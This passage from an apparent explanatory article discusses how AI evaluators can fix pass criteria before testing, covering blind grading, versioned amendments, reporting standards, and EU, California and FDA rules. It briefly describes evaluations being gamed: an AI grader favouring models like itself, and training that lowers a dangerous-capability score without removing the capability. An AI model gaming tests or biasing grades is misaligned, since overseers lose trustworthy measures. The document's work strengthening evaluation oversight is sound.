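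Sealing the test questions protects them less than it seems to. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer receives every question during the test, so the evaluator must either trust the developer's promise not to keep them or run the model on neutral servers. Each published score also reveals a little about the test. Reporting only whether the model passed reveals this information more slowly, but readers then can't see the score.

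In blind grading, the grader doesn't know which model wrote a reply or how close the count is to the limit. If the rule allows 12 failures, a grader who knows that a doubtful reply would be the thirteenth may find a reason to excuse it. Blinding fails when the grader recognises a model's style, and an AI grader may favour models that write as it does. The newsletter describes a test of whether chatbots behave like clingy romantic partners, in which a Claude Opus model assigned every violation and Claude models came top in four of the nine categories. A grader from another company would help show whether they deserved those places.

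A third party can also hold the criterion or apply it. Holding it prevents unnoticed changes, while applying it also takes borderline decisions away from people with a product to release. Outside evaluators often don't apply the criterion. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows it may still leave the developer to decide whether the score was good enough.

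One weakness of outside verdicts is that the developer usually chooses the evaluator and controls its access to the model. An evaluator who fails too many models may not get another contract. A regulator or a group of customers could assign evaluators instead, but someone other than the developer would then have to pay them.

### Changing a criterion in the open

Any criterion that lasts more than a few months will need changing, so it should include rules for how to change it. Each change gets a new version number, a date and a written reason, and the old version stays public. The developer reports results under both versions. The new version takes effect only after a delay, so that the model that prompted the change can't pass because of it.

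Suppose the chatbot from earlier sections gives 14 harmful replies to 400 requests. The 5% limit allows 12, so the chatbot fails. An engineer reads the flagged replies and finds that a copying error changed three requests about household chemicals, which now ask how to store the products safely. The grader marked two of the three answers as harmful because they named the products.

If the developer drops those three requests, the chatbot has 12 failures in 397 and passes. But the engineer looked only where the model had failed. Under the amendment rules, the developer would do the following:

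1. Publish the verdict under version 1.0, which is a fail with 14 out of 400.
2. Ask two reviewers who haven't seen the model's replies to check all 400 requests for the same fault. They find four more, all of which the model had passed.
3. Write version 1.1, which excludes the seven faulty requests and gives the date and the reason.
4. Report the result under version 1.1 as well. With 12 failures in 393, the upper bound is 4.9%, which is a pass.
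5. Test the model again on 400 fresh requests before releasing it, because version 1.1 applies only to later tests.

The retest gives an unacceptable model a second chance to pass by luck. If testers found a fault after every fail, the error rate would rise from about 4% to 7%.

The developer could have avoided the retest by planning for faulty requests. Version 1.0 might have required the two reviewers to check every request before anyone saw a score, and allowed them to exclude up to 2% of the set. The seven faulty requests were 1.75% of the 400, so the official result would have been 12 out of 393 from the start.

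A 90-day delay before rule changes take effect might have changed some real decisions. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under such a delay, it would have had to meet the old standard, hold the model back or publish an exception. The delay should apply only to changes that loosen a rule, since a developer that discovers a new danger needs to tighten its rules immediately. Developers may call a loosening a clarification, so it seems safer to delay any change whose direction is disputed. A company that foresees a bad result four months ahead could still loosen its rule in time.

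The PRML project has changed one of its own criteria. The original criterion, on the project's Manifund page, was that another evaluation framework had to adopt PRML by 1 December 2026. On 29 August the author announced that the deadline was now 1 February 2027, and that a paid contract or an organisation requiring PRML receipts would also count. If none of these happens, the project will go into maintenance mode.

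Both changes make the test easier. The author disclosed them and linked the new date to pending funding decisions. The author also wrote that both changes were already in an internal record, which outsiders can't check. This is better than what most AI developers do, but readers still can't tell whether the author would have moved the deadline if adoption had been going well.

### Stating what would have changed the conclusion

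A report can name the result that would have reversed its conclusion, so that readers can check the conclusion against it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under STREAM, a developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, the "falsification" conditions for its overall conclusions, and whether it preregistered those conditions.

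Here is an invented passage from a report that meets both requirements: "We conclude that the model gives novices little help. We would have concluded otherwise if it had scored above 60%. We registered that limit on 3 March and began testing on 10 March." STREAM also asks how long the developer allowed to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about them. Readers may reasonably trust a verdict less if a team reached it overnight.

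STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could therefore follow STREAM and still state a condition that no result could meet, like Anthropic's upper warning level in the Opus 4 trial.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against the standard. It counted how many of the applicable items each report met, at least in part, for each test:

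| Model report | Test | Items met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

These reports were relatively detailed for their time. Together they met 16 of the 23 items at least in part, so most of the standard is achievable. The totals combine items on basic facts, such as the number of questions, with the falsification item, so they are evidence of patchy reporting in general, not of how often developers register their criteria.

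*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice to list what a complete report should contain. One of the list's five parts covers decisions made before the test, including the protocol, the scoring method, which data to hold back, pilot runs, and checks for leaked questions or gaming. The list also includes preregistration of the design.

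Their public platform applies the list to published results for 5,816 models. The platform fills in its fields from published material, and developers seldom publish the commitments they make before a run, so it leaves most of those commitments to separate preregistration systems. That makes the platform easier to adopt, but readers must look elsewhere to find out when a developer chose its threshold.

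According to PRML's author, the platform's preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This may reflect where the platform gets its data as much as how rarely evaluators preregister. The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in about half the groups. A third party may therefore reach a different verdict from the developer simply because it used different settings.

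Evaluators seem to agree on some general principles. A post from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on the work of the network behind the NAAIMES document advises evaluators to be clear about which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. Evals-Consensus, a separate initiative, published guidance in June 2026 after a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes that process as functionally preregistered. None of this guidance is binding, and it is harder to let an outsider verify that criteria were set first than to agree that they should be.

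### What the EU, California and the FDA require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The criteria are normally tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

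The code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, such as the chance that testers failed to draw out everything a model can do. This margin resembles a guard band, but the code doesn't prescribe how wide it must be. When signatories update their framework, they must record the version number, the date and their reasons. The European Commission's AI Office receives the frameworks and can ask questions about them. None of this requires a developer to choose its criterion before seeing any of the model's scores.

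California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The 30 days run from the change, so a developer can loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards. The law sets no standard for the justification. Its main benefit is that a developer can no longer legally drop a limit without explaining why, if dropping it counts as a material change.

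The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes furthest, though only for medical devices. A manufacturer of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, sets out how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again if each one passes.

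Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows retraining if the lower confidence bound on recall stays at 90% or more. If a retrained version has a lower bound of 89%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. To lower the threshold to 88%, the manufacturer would have to go back to the regulator.

| Rules | What they fix | Who checks | Must there be a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
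| EU code of practice | Acceptance criteria, a safety margin, a record of changes | The AI Office | The tiers must be measurable, but the developer chooses them |
| California's SB 53 | A public framework and a reason for each material change | The Attorney General | No |
| FDA change control plan | Permitted changes and the tests they must pass | The FDA, before it authorises the plan | The plan needs acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer proposes |

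Only the FDA's arrangement lets somebody outside the company veto a change to the criterion. It would be hard to copy for frontier models. A stroke detector performs one task, and doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke. The FDA's approach covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, and a new general-purpose model can do things that its developer did not plan.

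### Cost, leaks, gaming and rigidity

Hashing and timestamping a file is quick and nearly free. Most of the time and money goes into writing a complete criterion, keeping fresh questions in reserve and having someone compare the plan with the report, as the COMPare team did for medical trials. A small developer might reasonably save the full procedure for decisions where a false pass could do serious harm.

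One assurance firm told PRML's author that it has less need for another layer of proof because it already fixes criteria in its assessment plans before testing. The author calls this the best objection so far. In reply, the author can point to Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. By the author's count, a reader can work out the decision rule in only three of the sandbox's 29 published case studies, and only one gives an explicit number. The author has a product to promote, and a firm may have fixed a rule without publishing it. But in most of these cases, a customer would have to take the firm's word that it fixed the rule before testing.

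Publishing a criterion can also leak the test. Publishing a hash of the file instead helps only if the rest of the file is hard to guess. If outsiders know everything except a threshold stated to a tenth of a percentage point, they can hash all 1,000 or so possible files and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. Some details must stay secret even after the test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report.

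Developers may train a model specifically to meet the published threshold. How much this matters depends on what the test measures. If a developer trains a chatbot until it answers fewer than 5% of harmful requests that weren't in its training data, the rule has worked, although the developer has little reason to aim for 1%. If the test measures a dangerous capability, training might lower the score without removing the capability, so an attacker could recover it.

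In most cases, it seems better to keep the questions secret and the threshold public than to publish only a hash of the threshold until after the verdict. If the threshold were secret, nobody could object to a lax limit before it applied, and repeated tests would gradually reveal it anyway. For example, if one model passes with a 4.1% failure rate and another fails with 4.6%, the limit lies between those two rates.

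The last objection is that a locked criterion will sometimes be wrong. PREP-Eval, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, treats preregistration as a way to make later changes of goal visible without forbidding them. Timestamping a criterion doesn't prevent anyone from overruling the verdict either. If a test breaks unexpectedly, the developer can publish the original result, explain the fault and name the person who decided to set the result aside. This leaves room for judgement, but makes it hard for a developer to hide that it needs an exception for every release.
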